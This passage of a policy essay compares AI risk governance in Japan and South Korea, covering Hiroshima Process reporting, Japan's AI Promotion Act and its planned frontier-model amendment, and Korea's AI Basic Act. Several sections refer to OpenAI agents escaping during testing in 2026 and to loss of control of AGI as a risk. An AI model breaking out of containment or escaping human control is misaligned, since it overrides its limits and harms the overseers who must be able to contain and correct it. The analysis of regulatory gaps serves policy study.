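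These are single answers from long reports that also have questions on bias and security, so it would be wrong to conclude that OpenAI ignores discrimination or that NTT ignores weapons. The companies also do different work. But NTT's website makes its starting point clear. It describes the risks NTT's divisions must manage as possible fines, breaches of contract, and social and ethical criticism. The OECD published all three answers, including Anthropic's (2025), which gave no definition on the form and directed readers to a section of the company's website.

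### How far one list settles the priorities

The G7 could easily include both everyday and catastrophic risks because the code is not binding. Non-binding guidelines had also made compromise easier for Japan's drafters in 2017. The code includes the words "as appropriate", so each developer decides which risks deserve its attention.

Some of this freedom is sensible. A company that installs chatbots for shops has no good reason to test whether they can help with nuclear weapons, and the code calls for measures in proportion to the risk. But a reader often can't tell whether a firm left out a risk because it is irrelevant or because the firm neglected it.

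The choice seems to depend on a firm's size and business. Bogen and colleagues found that telecommunications operators and IT services firms engaged little with frontier risks, meaning those of the most capable models. An OECD (2025) analysis published that September found that larger developers tended to have more advanced ways of assessing risks to society as a whole. Smaller ones concentrated on specific risks and informed clients through contracts, according to a summary by the regulatory news service MLex (2025). Most of the Japanese companies that reported in 2025 were telecoms operators or large technology groups such as Hitachi and Fujitsu, so Japan's high participation probably brought little new work on catastrophic risk.

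The OECD's *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, a post about interviews with participating firms, warned that organisations often use the word "safety" differently and proposed a shared glossary. Two firms can therefore both report that they test for safety when one tests for insulting output and the other for risks involving weapons.

The revised questionnaire of May 2026 makes some of these choices easier to see. OECD (2026) announced a simpler form that distinguishes firms that build models from those that build applications or use them. In the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0*, an organisation can tick a box if it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, such as those developers promised at the 2024 Seoul summit. Other boxes cover risks to vulnerable groups and assessments of effects on basic rights. Firms don't have to tick any of these boxes, but researchers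 can now count the ones left blank.

They have begun with AI agents. The OECD's *Inside AI risk management* draws on 31 reports that organisations submitted between June and September 2026, and its *Governing agentic AI* finds that 26 of those organisations build or use agents. Twenty of the 26 reported specific ways of identifying the risks, and only eight described assessments that also covered the tools, data and other systems an agent can reach. The other six reported no agent-specific method, in the same year that agents broke out of tests at OpenAI and other developers.

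The code is fairly weak evidence about the rivalry between ethics and safety advocates. Governments negotiated it, and they can agree on a text while campaigners keep attacking each other. The American and British governments accepted the same list as Japan, so a combined list cannot by itself explain why advocates in Japan quarrel less.

### Objections to voluntary reporting

Bogen and colleagues support the framework but doubt that public reports alone can ensure good risk management. They warn that people may come to regard the reports as public relations unless outsiders can see how companies carry out what they describe. They want firms to disclose whether an independent auditor has checked any of their answers. Even organisations that helped design the framework have been hesitant to report. Fewer than half of the 17 on its task force submitted a report in the first round.

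Yoshinaga replies that binding global rules remain unlikely because countries differ in legal tradition, institutions and technical capacity, and that broad principles let governments agree now and move closer together over time. The growth of the Hiroshima Process Friends Group, whose member governments back the process, partly supports this argument. Japan and its partners launched the group in May 2024, and by October 2025 it had 58 countries and regions, far more than the G7 could have bound by treaty in that time. Yoshinaga also argues that Japanese companies tend to follow non-binding official guidelines because they fear for their reputation and expect stricter rules if they don't.

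This is a good defence of the code's broad wording but a weaker defence of its lack of checks, because governments could have kept the same principles and still asked for an outside audit of a few answers. Companies also have their own reasons to resist closer comparison. Bogen and colleagues report that University of Tokyo researchers met objections to a proposal to score or rank the reports when they interviewed eleven participating firms. Yoshinaga accepts that the model depends on trust and that Japan may need stronger regulation if voluntary measures fail.

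National law could give the reports more weight. CSIS suggests that Japanese officials might use the framework when they investigate advanced models under the AI Promotion Act, and firms have asked for their Hiroshima reports to count under Japanese law. False or evasive answers would then have greater consequences, but officials would still have to check the answers themselves.

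## Japan's AI law, from promotion to duties for the most capable models

Under the AI Promotion Act of 2025, Japanese officials can ask a company how it handles the risks of its AI, but they cannot punish it for refusing to answer. In November 2026 a government panel outlined an amendment that would introduce duties and penalties for providers of the most capable models. The duties would cover only a few dangers, mainly cyberattacks, terrorism with weapons of mass destruction, and AI systems that behave unexpectedly. Japan would still rely on existing laws and guidelines for discrimination, privacy and copyright.

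### The frontier-model proposal of 2024

The idea predates the Act. In February 2024 four lawyers and a professor, all volunteers from a working group of the ruling Liberal Democratic Party (LDP), drafted a proposal on the legal governance of AI, *責任あるAIの推進のための法的ガバナンスに関する素案* (Tonomura, Okada, Ikugai and colleagues, 2024). They started from the Hiroshima Process, asked whether frontier models needed their own law, and argued that Europe, the United States and China were all moving towards one. The American example was weak, as they partly acknowledged, because President Biden's executive order of October 2023 directly bound only federal agencies. President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

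The LDP's AI project team was more cautious about binding law. Its *AIホワイトペーパー 2024 ステージⅡにおける新戦略* (2024), published that April, recommended voluntary action with the minimum necessary binding law, and its subtitle was a promise to make Japan the world's most AI-friendly country. In May the government's AI Strategy Team left the question open. Its *「AI制度に関する考え方」について* (2024) had a separate heading for developers of high-impact, high-risk AI, alongside headings on misuse, disinformation and intellectual property.

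### Why the interim report preferred existing law

In July 2024 the government set up a study group under the AI Strategy Council, its panel of outside advisers, to consider whether Japan needed an AI law. Yutaka Matsuo, who had worked on the principles of 2016 and 2019, chaired both bodies. The study group included the head of J-AISI and representatives of Keidanren and an association of consumer advisers. After a public consultation that drew 4,557 comments, the two bodies published their interim report, *中間とりまとめ* (2025), in February 2025.

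The members cited a survey of 17 countries in which 77% of Japanese respondents thought AI needed regulating. Only 13% thought existing rules made it safe to use, the lowest share of any country. But the members also worried about how little people in Japan used AI. Another survey had found that 9.1% of individuals in Japan used generative AI, compared with 46.3% in the United States and 56.3% in China.

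The members argued against a broad statute partly because they feared that Japanese companies, which they described as generally conscientious about obeying the law, would give up useful research to be sure of complying with a new rule. Defenders of soft law cite the same conscientiousness to argue that these companies will follow guidelines without penalties. The members accepted that penalties make rules more effective and that guidelines depend on goodwill. They concluded that the state should try existing laws first and pass new ones only where it could not expect voluntary efforts to work.

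To show how much those laws already covered, they listed 14 AI risks and the main statutes that applied to each. Five of the rows show how differently the method worked across risks.

| Risk | Example | Existing law named in the report |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | AI makes unsuitable decisions on hiring, dismissal or staff appraisal | Labour, privacy and anti-discrimination laws, among others |
| Deepfakes | Someone puts a real person's face into sexual images | Penal Code, Civil Code and others |
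| Cyberattack | Someone uses generative AI to write a computer virus | Penal Code and the law on unauthorised access |
| Harmful relationships with AI | A person absorbed in conversations with AI despairs and commits suicide | Basic Act on Suicide Prevention |
| Loss of control of AGI | People can no longer control the system and society falls into disorder | None |

Loss of control was the only one of the 14 for which they could not name a law. By their own reasoning, that made it the best candidate for new legislation, but they proposed none. They mentioned AGI only as something some people expected in the future, which may explain why they didn't propose a law.

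The members treated chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and cyberattacks as matters of national security, and left further study of them to the responsible ministries. They wrote that the government should consider changing the law if new risks appeared that existing arrangements could not handle.

Jun Okada, Keiji Tonomura and Naoto Ikugai, who led the writing of the 2024 proposal, all took part in this postponement. Okada sat on the Council, and Tonomura and Ikugai sat on the study group. All three are among the seven members of the working group that took up frontier models again in 2026.

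### How the AI Promotion Act works

The Diet, Japan's parliament, passed the Act on 28 May 2025, and it came fully into force on 1 September. The Cabinet Office's *人工知能戦略専門調査会における検討状況について* (2025) gives two reasons for the Act: Japan was behind in developing and using AI, and many people were anxious about the technology. The Act's official aims are to improve people's lives and develop the economy, and the Cabinet Office wanted Japan to become the easiest country in which to develop and use AI.

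Much of the Act organises the government itself. It created an AI Strategy Headquarters. The prime minister leads it, every minister is a member, and it can ask other public bodies to cooperate. The government must also draw up a basic plan for promoting AI research and use. The Act commits the state to support research, shared computing facilities and training, and to take part in writing international rules.

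Three articles deal more directly with risk:

- **Article 7** asks businesses that use AI in their products or services to cooperate with government measures.
- **Article 13** provides for voluntary guidelines in line with international norms. The Cabinet Office's draft, *ＡＩ法に基づく指針骨子（案）の概要*, builds on the Social Principles and includes fairness, privacy, safety and transparency.
- **Article 16** lets the state collect information about AI, analyse cases in which improper development or use has infringed people's rights, and respond with guidance, advice or other necessary measures.

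Suppose an AI recruitment service rejects qualified applicants because of their ethnicity. Under Article 16, officials could ask the provider for information, study what went wrong and advise it on how to correct the system. The provider ought to cooperate, but the Act sets no penalty for ignoring officials, so any compulsion would have to come from another law.

Like agile governance, Article 16 relies on learning from past harm, so it works better for addressing discrimination than catastrophic risk. A more basic weakness became clear in 2026, after some businesses refused to cooperate with officials' inquiries under the article.

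### From the first basic plan to the second

The government adopted its first basic plan in December 2025. On 10 July 2026 the headquarters approved a draft of a second plan to replace it, which Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi summarised in remarks her office published as *人工知能戦略本部* (2026).

She spoke mostly about growth. Under "Japan AX" (AI transformation), the government would invest with private firms in AI for particular industries and in AI that operates robots and other machines. It would focus on areas such as robotics, defence, cybersecurity and fields with labour shortages. She also promised a fundamental review of regulations written without AI in mind.

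She named one risk, the misuse of highly capable AI for cyberattacks. To address such risks, the government would review the AI Promotion Act and strengthen J-AISI so that the state could evaluate these models. She did not mention loss of control, although as communications minister in 2016 she had presented the G7 with a principle of controllability. Her remarks only summarized the plan, but they suggest that misuse was the more pressing concern that July.

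She spoke a few weeks before OpenAI's disclosure about its escaped agents. By the autumn, the government's advisers were discussing unexpected AI behaviour alongside deliberate misuse. The incidents probably contributed to this change, but they don't explain the review itself, because Takaichi had announced it earlier.

### The working group of autumn 2026

The Cabinet Office gave the review to a working group chaired by Joji Shishido, a law professor at the University of Tokyo. Its members are the three people who wrote the 2024 proposal, a professor at the Institute of Science Tokyo, the chief executive of the AI company ABEJA and a representative of Keidanren. It has no member from a consumer, civil liberties or creators' group, whereas the earlier study group included the consumer advisers' association.

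At the first meeting, on 28 October, Akihisa Shiozaki, a state minister at the Cabinet Office, told members that they could no longer treat the matter as a simple choice between stricter and looser regulation. In a chapter heading of *AIホワイトペーパー2.0* (2026) that May, the LDP had similarly called for a shift from the strength of regulation to the "design of trust".

The minutes do not name speakers. According to 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討 政府の作業部会が素案* (2026), a Japanese news report based on the Cabinet Office's papers, one member thought the state might now need binding law to obtain some kinds of information. Another noted that Article 16 assumes someone's rights have already been infringed, and asked whether officials could demand a report when harm was only likely. Members also pointed out that industry laws apply close to the point of use and so leave model development and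 testing unregulated.

Others wanted to keep any new law narrow. They warned against putting every risk under AI legislation when privacy law or industry rules could deal with it, and said companies would become overcautious if they could not tell whether the law applied to them. Harder questions also came up, including emergency orders, immediate criminal penalties, and open-weight models whose developer nobody can identify.

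On 11 November officials gave the group a method for deciding what to regulate. They divided AI into models above a certain level of capability and all others, and risks into specified risks and all others. Only the specified risks of the more capable models would need binding law. Existing laws and guidelines would cover everything else.

A company might, for example, offer one very capable model to both scientists and recruiters. It would have a new legal duty to prevent the model from helping someone make a biological weapon. If the same model ranked female applicants too low, labour law and the guidelines would apply, as they do now. If a criminal used a much weaker model to write a virus, the police could charge the criminal, but the provider would have no duty under the amendment. The officials limited the duties by kind of harm as well as by kind of model, so providers of even the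 most advanced systems would have binding safety duties for only some of what those systems do.

The capability threshold is still undecided. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its developer used at least 10²⁵ computing operations to train it, while California and some other American states use 10²⁶. Some members doubted that computing power alone would work as a measure, because developers need less of it over time to reach the same capability. These members wanted tests of what a model can do. The interim report had raised a similar doubt in 2025.

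### The duties and the indirect penalties

The group produced a fuller outline on 18 November, which 日本時事新聞 describes in detail in *AI法見直しの骨子案、罰則は報告や命令に従わない場合に限る 海外事業者も対象* (2026). Members wrote that regulating AI development or use as such would be inappropriate, and that Japan did not need to change its policy of promoting AI. They proposed binding rules only for AI that could seriously disrupt society, either because someone misuses it for a cyberattack or for terrorism with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons, or because it acts unexpectedly.

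| | AI Promotion Act, 2025 | Outline of 18 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety measures | Voluntary guidelines | Legal duty for providers of the most capable models |
| Information | Officials may inquire, and businesses should cooperate | Duty to report serious harm and to answer official requests |
| Intervention | Guidance and advice | Recommendations and orders |
| Penalties | None | For breaking a reporting duty or an order |
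| J-AISI | No statutory role in the main provisions | A larger role, still undefined |

If a provider neglected its safety measures, officials would first recommend what it should do and could then order it to act. They could penalise it only if it disobeyed them. The same would apply to a provider that refused to hand over information. Members called this an indirect penalty, but they were slightly inconsistent about when it would apply, mentioning breaches of orders in one place and disregard of recommendations in another.

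This should help with the companies that would not cooperate under Article 16. It also goes further than that article, because members wanted officials to be able to gather information when serious harm was likely, not only after it had occurred. But the group rejected direct punishment for unsafe conduct and did not propose that the state approve models before release. If a model were already helping someone attack a hospital network, a recommendation followed by an order could be too slow.

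The duties would apply to foreign providers whose services people in Japan use to a certain extent. A company that builds a chatbot on another firm's model would probably not have the same duties, because members thought the original provider should make the model safe. Specialised services with little potential for harm might also be exempt.

Tying the law to services may leave out models that are still being tested. OpenAI's agents broke out while the company was testing them, and a model at that stage may have no users in Japan. Officials said on 11 November that they would work out how to treat research, development and provision, but the later outline concentrates on providers. A Japanese hospital could therefore be attacked by an escaped model whose developer had no duty under Japanese law to contain it, unless the final wording covers testing by companies that already provide other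 models in Japan.

On 27 November the government's AI strategy panel presented the outline of a bill. Jiji Press's *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026) emphasised the duty to prevent cyberattacks and suggested that officials had OpenAI and Anthropic in mind. The Chinese technology site IT之家, relaying Japan's Kyodo news agency in *日本拟修改人工智能法* (2026), focused more on loss of control and the reporting of major accidents.

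The size of the penalties is less certain. Faisal (2026), in *Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth*, reported fines of up to 100 million yen (about $628,000), inspections of company premises and prison terms of up to a year. Neither the outline of 18 November nor Jiji's English report contains these figures. For a company the size of Google, such a fine would matter much less than the order it enforces. According to Jiji, the government wants to finish the bill early and submit it to the Diet.

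### What the companies asked for

The working group heard from six companies on 11 November: NTT, Sakana AI, SB Intuitions, Anthropic Japan, Google and OpenAI Japan. The Cabinet Office withheld Sakana AI's and OpenAI Japan's papers. 日本時事新聞 describes three of the other papers.

Anthropic Japan told the group that voluntary efforts by developers were insufficient. It supported binding rules for developers of the most advanced models, including requirements to report serious incidents and produce a risk report every six months. It also wanted countries to accept one another's evaluations and asked that a company's report under the Hiroshima Process count towards its legal duties in Japan.

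Google advised against rigid rules and opposed any duty that a company must meet before offering a model. It said companies should have to report only incidents that had caused serious damage in Japan, through a system consistent with existing cyber incident reporting. It wanted the same safety standards for every provider, regardless of size, nationality or whether the provider publishes its model weights.

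SB Intuitions, which develops Japanese language models for the SoftBank group, was worried about trade secrets and competition. It argued that if the law did not apply to services run from abroad, the companies that took precautions in Japan would bear the whole burden.

The group adopted several of these ideas a week later. It promised to protect confidential information, avoid duplicate reports, keep Japan's rules compatible with those of other countries and include foreign providers. The companies may not have persuaded it, since members had already raised the enforcement of rules against foreign firms on 28 October, and the 2025 interim report had recommended covering them. The group also went further than Google wanted, since it would let officials ask for information before any damage had occurred.

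None of the three companies asked the group to deal with discrimination or copyright instead of weapons and cyberattacks. This is unsurprising, because the Cabinet Office had asked them about AI's risks, specifically mentioning cyberattack and terrorism, and they had no commercial reason to invite wider regulation.

### The harms left to existing law

If the Diet passes the bill in this form, Japan will give catastrophic risk a higher legal priority than everyday harm. A provider could face a penalty under the Act for defying an order about biological weapons, but it would face none for ignoring official advice about a biased recruitment tool unless it had broken another law. Critics in the English-language dispute have long feared this kind of outcome.

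The Japanese argument for the division differs from the one those critics attack. The working group argued that individual laws and guidelines already deal with most harms and that new legislation should cover what they miss. It did not claim that discrimination matters less than terrorism. Legislating only for the gaps is a reasonable way to avoid two sets of rules for the same conduct, and the table in the interim report gives the argument some support. A victim of a sexual deepfake can already turn to criminal and civil law, whereas the table lists no law on losing control of AGI.

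But they sometimes counted a harm as covered because a statute on the general subject existed. A basic act on suicide prevention does not specify what a chatbot company must do when a user becomes dangerously dependent on its product. Labour law may forbid a discriminatory rejection, but an applicant who doesn't know that AI ranked her, or how, will struggle to prove discrimination. To justify leaving these harms out, the government would need to show that people can obtain a remedy under the laws it relies on.

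Those laws are changing too. On the day the headquarters approved the second basic plan, the upper house passed a revision of the privacy law. The revision loosens restrictions on using personal data to develop AI and strengthens safeguards against misuse, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Japan eases privacy rules to boost AI development* (2026). Ziegler's *Japan plant umfassende Gesetzesreformen für den Einsatz künstlicher Intelligenz* (2026) reports that in December the government announced a review of more than 16,000 laws and other rules to accommodate AI. Neither measure necessarily weakens protection, but existing law is a less stable safeguard than the working group's argument implies.

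Guidelines will cover much of the rest. On 30 October the communications ministry began another revision of the AI Guidelines for Business, due in March 2027. 日本時事新聞's *AI事業者ガイドライン、来年3月に更新版 AIエージェントの権限や停止の対策を体系化* (2026) describes proposals to give AI agents no more access than they need and to stop them when something goes wrong. Both are ways of keeping control of AI, so the guidelines would address safety as well as ethics, rather than leaving safety to the law. An agent below the capability threshold could delete a company's records without triggering any of the new duties.

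Creators were unhappy with voluntary rules before the bill appeared. On 18 August a government panel approved non-binding draft principles on transparency for generative AI, amid growing concern about copyright. The Communist Party's newspaper, Shimbun Akahata, complained in *生成ＡＩ規制骨抜き* (2026) that the government had gutted regulation and neglected the protection of rights. Its complaint was about weak copyright rules, and could not have been about the division in the bill, because officials had not yet drawn that up.

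Rights, consumer and creators' groups had little part in drawing that division. None had a seat on the working group, which on 11 November took evidence only from AI companies. The outline of the bill was barely a week old in early December, so silence from these groups would not have meant that they accepted it. The debate in the Diet will be a better test. If creators or consumer groups ask legislators to extend the new penalties to copyright or discrimination, and AI safety advocates resist because they want a narrow bill that passes quickly, the two sides will be making competing demands on one law, which seems not to have happened in Japan so far.

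## How South Korea's AI Basic Act joins promotion, trust and safety

South Korea's AI Basic Act covers most of what Japan divides between its AI Promotion Act, the planned amendment and the business guidelines. The Korean law, in force since 22 January 2026, supports the AI industry and places duties on companies whose AI helps decide who gets a loan or a job. It also has a safety article for models trained with very large amounts of computing power. The maximum fine is small, and the government has promised not to impose any fines until at least January 2027.

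### From 19 bills to one act

Legislators from the governing and opposition parties proposed at least 19 AI bills over more than three years, according to kmoonshot's unsigned web page *The Framework Act on Artificial Intelligence*. A standing committee of the National Assembly created the Act by merging AI bills into a single text. The Assembly passed it on 26 December 2024, and the government promulgated it on 21 January 2025.

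South Korea's AI Basic Act looks like a milder version of the EU's AI Act. Park (2026), in *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul*, traces this partly to the Ministry of Science and ICT (MSIT), which wanted to pass a law quickly and extend its authority to AI. The ministry also had to satisfy civic groups and progressive legislators, who wanted strict safeguards. The term "high-impact AI" draws partly on a Canadian bill that lapsed in January 2025.

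Merging bills gives ethics and safety advocates less reason to compete, because a committee can write an article for each concern. It can do the same for industry, which got the most articles in the Act, as the official English list from the Ministry of Science and ICT (2026) shows.

| Chapter | Articles | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| General provisions | 1–5 | Purpose, definitions and scope |
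| Governance | 6–12 | National plan, presidential council, policy centre, K-AISI |
| Technology and industry | 13–26 | Research, training data, small firms, start-ups, data centres |
| Ethics and trustworthiness | 27–36 | Ethics principles, certification, duties for businesses |
| Supplementary provisions | 37–41 | Funding, statistics, investigations |
| Penalties | 42–43 | Penalties and administrative fines |

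The Act has 46 articles, including three that legislators have added since 2025. Seventeen promote technology and industry, including all three new ones, while only six (Articles 31 to 36) place duties on AI businesses. This fits 양승엽's judgement in *한국 인공지능기본법의 내용과 사회보장제도 내 한계* (2025) that the Act mixes a European concern for basic rights with an American concern for industry and leans towards industry. Counting articles is a crude measure, though, since one duty can matter more to a company than several offers of support.

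Article 1 also names both aims. In CSET's translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), the Act is meant to protect human rights and dignity and improve the quality of life while strengthening national competitiveness.

### The national plan and support for industry

Under Article 6, MSIT must draw up a national AI plan every three years. A council chaired by the president approves the plan (Articles 7 to 9). *One Law Sets South Korea’s AI Policy*, a critical study from the Washington think tank ITIF, explains that the council can also recommend changes to other laws, and the ministry responsible must then prepare a plan to carry them out. ITIF supports central planning but thinks this power goes too far, arguing that health or transport officials understand the risks in their fields better than a general council.

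The council and MSIT issued the current plan, *대한민국 인공지능행동계획* (2026), in February after about a hundred meetings. It covers twelve strategic fields for 2026 to 2028, including computing infrastructure, talent, Korean AI models, regulatory reform, culture and defence. None of the twelve headings mentions safety or ethics, although one refers to an "AI basic society", the government's term for spreading AI's benefits widely.

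Most of the industry chapter sets out what the government should support. Article 13 covers research and the safe use of AI, Article 15 covers training data, and Article 25 covers data centres. Article 17 gives priority to small and medium-sized firms. ITIF opposes this, arguing that larger firms also need help to compete abroad. The money for this support comes from a much larger national investment programme.

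### The ethics principles of 2020 and 2026

Article 27 provides for national AI ethics principles, and MSIT announced a set on 24 August 2026. Like South Korea's ethics standards of December 2020, they are voluntary. The new text is shorter and replaces a value about technology with one about humanity.

| | Standards of 2020 | Principles of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Values | Human dignity; the common good of society; technology fit for its purpose | Human dignity; the common good; the sustainability of humanity |
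| Guidance | Ten requirements: human rights, privacy, diversity, prevention of harm, public benefit, solidarity, data management, accountability, safety, transparency | Seven principles: human-centredness, privacy, fairness and inclusiveness, accountability, safety, reliability, transparency |
| Penalties | None | None |

The ministry used "the sustainability of humanity" to mean that AI should benefit future generations as well as the present one, Lee (2026) reports in *Korea's AI ethics principles lack binding force, specificity*. This is milder than the debate about extinction that the phrase may bring to mind for English-speaking readers. The safety principle likewise calls for risk management suited to each system's purpose and does not single out the most capable models.

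The principle of human-centredness is more useful to both ethics and safety advocates. Under this principle, developers should define what an AI system is for, let people intervene when necessary, and guard against too much reliance on automated systems. A researcher worried about unfair dismissals and one worried about AI agents escaping human control could both ask for these measures.

The principles may not change much. Choi Kyoung-jin, who directs an AI policy centre at Gachon University, told Lee that they are a declaration of values, with "no sanctions for not following them". An unnamed industry official said that companies had to do what the principles describe anyway. MSIT plans to add case studies and sector-specific checklists, much as Japanese officials turned the Social Principles into guidelines for business. But South Korean companies in the Act's listed areas already have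 legal duties on transparency and human supervision, so the new principles will matter mainly to everyone else.

### What counts as high-impact AI

The Act's high-impact category covers AI that may seriously affect life, physical safety or basic rights and that someone uses in a listed area. There are ten such areas:

- energy supply
- production of drinking water
- health care
- medical devices
- nuclear materials and facilities
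- analysis of biometric data in criminal investigations
- judgements that greatly affect a person's rights or duties, such as hiring and loan decisions
- transport
- decisions by public bodies that affect the public, such as who qualifies for a service
- assessment of pupils up to secondary school

The AI Basic Act puts AI in a nuclear plant and AI that marks schoolwork in one category, with the same duties. Some of the areas it lists concern physical disaster and others unfair treatment, and legislators did not rank them. The government can add more areas by decree.

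Being in a listed area is the first of two tests, and the company must also judge how serious the effect is. Under MSIT's guidance, it should consider the extent and severity of the risk, how often harm might occur, what a malfunction would do and how much people actually intervene. The lawyer 이근우 (2026), in *[AI & LAW] '고영향 AI'라는 낯선 이름*, compares two recruitment tools. One corrects spelling mistakes in CVs, so it only assists the recruiter. The other scores and ranks applicants, so in practice it may decide who is rejected. If the recruiter simply copies the ranking, the company can't easily avoid the rules by showing that a person signed the form.

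Article 33 requires companies to do this review before they launch a product. If unsure, they can ask MSIT to confirm the answer. The lawyer advises them to record their reasoning even when they conclude the rules do not apply, because otherwise they cannot prove they checked.

Article 34 requires companies whose AI counts as high-impact to manage its risks, protect users, arrange for human supervision and keep records. It also requires them to be ready to explain the main criteria behind a result and summarise the training data. Article 35 requires them only to make an effort to assess the AI's effects on basic rights.

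### A bank that uses a foreign model

Suppose a Korean bank uses an American company's language model to build a service that screens online loan applications. The model reads each application and gives it a score, which a bank employee normally accepts.

The Act distinguishes businesses that develop and provide AI from those that use another company's AI to provide a product or service. 이광욱 (2026), in *[AI & LAW] 우리 회사 'AI 지도' 그려야*, gives the example of an online shop that builds a customer-service chatbot on an outside language model. The shop belongs to the second group, and on that reading so does the bank, while the American company belongs to the first. The Act applies to the American company even though it operates from abroad, because the law also covers AI that affects users or markets in South Korea, as the law firm Cooley explains.

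| Article | The bank | The foreign developer |
|---|---|---|
| 31: transparency | Tell applicants beforehand that the service uses AI | Tell its own customers, and mark generated output |
| 32: safety of large models | None, unless it trains such a model itself | Manage risks and report to MSIT, if the model meets the decree's conditions |
| 33: advance review | Check whether the service is high-impact | Check whether the product it supplies is high-impact |
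| 34: high-impact AI | Manage risks, explain results, protect users, supervise the system and keep records | The same, if its own product is high-impact, for instance a ready-made loan-scoring tool |
| 35: impact assessment | Try to assess effects on basic rights | The same, on the same condition |
| 36: representative | None | Appoint one in South Korea, if it has no office there and is large enough |

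The bank therefore has most of the duties towards the applicant. It may struggle to perform them without the developer's help, because it has to describe the training data of a model it did not train. 이근우 recommends that such companies secure a contractual right to see the developer's assessment and the documents behind it.

A foreign developer is large enough to need a representative if its total revenue the previous year exceeded one trillion won (more than $681 million), its revenue from AI services exceeded ten billion won, or it averaged more than a million daily users in South Korea over the last three months of that year. The representative answers the government's questions and handles safety reports.

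Park thinks that MSIT's detailed rules have confused this division of labour. The Act was originally meant to protect "affected persons", such as loan applicants, from both developers and the businesses that use their models. MSIT's rules shifted the emphasis to "users", a term that can include the bank itself. A developer may then have to protect a bank that has far more control over the loan decision than the developer, while the applicant's position becomes less clear. MSIT itself helped to fund Park's research. The council has since asked for amendments to correct the problem.

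### When a model is large enough for the safety duty

Article 32 is the closest the Act comes to a law on catastrophic risk. It applies to AI systems trained with more computation than a threshold set in the enforcement decree. Cooley, citing MSIT's notice of the decree, gives the threshold as 10²⁶ operations. The responsible company must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, have measures to protect users, and report the results to MSIT.

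A common estimate of training compute is six operations per parameter per token. Parameters are, in effect, the model's weights, and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. For each token, the computer uses about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four to work out how to correct the parameters.

A model with 400 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, comes out well below the threshold:

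6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵

That is 36% of 10²⁶, so its developer would have no duty under Article 32. The same model would exceed the EU's lower threshold of 10²⁵ more than three times over. A model with 2 trillion parameters, trained on 20 trillion tokens, is on the other side of the Korean line:

6 × (2 × 10¹²) × (2 × 10¹³) = 2.4 × 10²⁶

The estimate is rough. For models that use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, the formula should include only the active ones. The decree also refers to cumulative computing, so a developer who keeps training a smaller model could eventually exceed the threshold.

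Crossing the threshold may not be enough to trigger the duty. The Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act Enforcement Decree Focuses on Flexibility and Promotion*, which covers the draft decree of September 2025, mentions two further conditions: the system uses advanced technology, and it could significantly affect life, physical safety or basic rights.

Unlike Japan's planned duty, which covers only a few specified dangers, the Korean duty includes basic rights. Article 32 requires a company to manage risks in general, and a very large model that discriminates could raise the same legal question as one that helps make a weapon. The text therefore treats ethics and safety equally, but it leaves the company more room to decide which risks to study.

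Like some of Japan's advisers, ITIF doubts that training compute reliably predicts how dangerous a model is. It wants legislators to drop the threshold and have K-AISI test systems after companies deploy them and publish the results. This would catch harmful small models that the threshold misses, but it would come too late for an AI agent that breaks out during a developer's own tests, as OpenAI's did in 2026. Article 32 applies throughout a system's life, so it comes closer to covering that case, but it may have the same gap as the Japanese outline because the Act's duties fall on businesses that provide AI.

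The Act also deliberately exempts AI for defence and national security, so its duties don't cover the military uses of AI that some people fear most.

### Small fines and a grace period

The maximum administrative fine is 30 million won, or about $21,000. According to Cooley, MSIT can impose it on a company that fails to tell users about AI, fails to appoint a required representative, refuses an inspection or disobeys a corrective order.

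That list includes no immediate fine for breaking most of the duties on high-impact AI or large models. If the bank could not explain its loan scores, MSIT would first have to order it to correct this, and could fine it only if it disobeyed. Japan's working group has proposed a similar indirect penalty, but the fine reported for the Japanese bill, 100 million yen, is about thirty times as large as the Korean one.

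As in Japan, an order could matter far more to a large company than the fine. MSIT can suspend a service that threatens safety, and the company would lose its Korean customers while the order lasted.

MSIT has promised a grace period of at least a year before it investigates or fines companies. 이근우 stresses that companies' duties still apply during this period. A bank launching a loan service in December 2026, for example, must review the service, but the ministry is unlikely to investigate or fine the bank if it doesn't. Nobody can yet judge, therefore, how the Act works when companies resist it.

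### The first year

South Korea has already amended the law during the grace period. Changes that took effect on 21 July 2026 require public bodies to consider AI products first when they buy, and they provide support for people who have difficulty using AI, according to Edaily's *AI기본법 시행 반년…‘세계 두 번째’ 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는* (2026). MSIT also introduced a way to confirm that a product counts as AI for public procurement, separate from the check for high-impact AI.

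On 13 October the cabinet approved another amendment, about training data. Newspim's *과기부, AI기본법 개정안 통과…데이터 연계·개방 의무화* (2026) describes a duty to share government-funded data through AI Hub, a public data service. Both sets of changes mainly promote AI, except for the July support for vulnerable groups, which concerns access to AI more than protection from it.

Companies, meanwhile, were trying to work out what the Act required of them. By late September, MSIT's help desk had received 461 online enquiries. Of these, 212 concerned transparency and 117 concerned high-impact AI (조, 2026, *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전*), together 71% of the total.

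The questions about transparency arise partly from a gap between the Act and MSIT's guidance. Under Article 31, businesses must mark what generative AI produces, and give clearer notice when a sound, image or video is hard to tell from reality. The guidance lets them use either a visible mark or an invisible one, such as machine-readable data. If the mark is invisible, they must also tell people at least once, in text or speech, that AI produced the material. Companies complain that this extra step makes invisible marks barely worth using. Lawyers add that a model's developer can insert such a mark far more easily than a business that only uses the model.

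The definition of high-impact AI causes more confusion. Hanyang University law professor Sun Ji-won told the same newspaper that people can disagree about what counts as a "significant" effect, and wants legislators or ministers to define it in binding rules instead of guidance.

At a public seminar on 16 November, the lawyer Kang Ji-won raised an even more basic problem (김, 2026, *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*). Kang described a bank that develops its own AI and uses it only internally to screen loans. The bank could argue that it has no duties as an AI business because it provides customers with loans, not AI. It might then not tell applicants that AI had assessed them, which would make it hard for them to challenge the result. Kang did not claim that the argument was correct, but wanted the government to rule it out.

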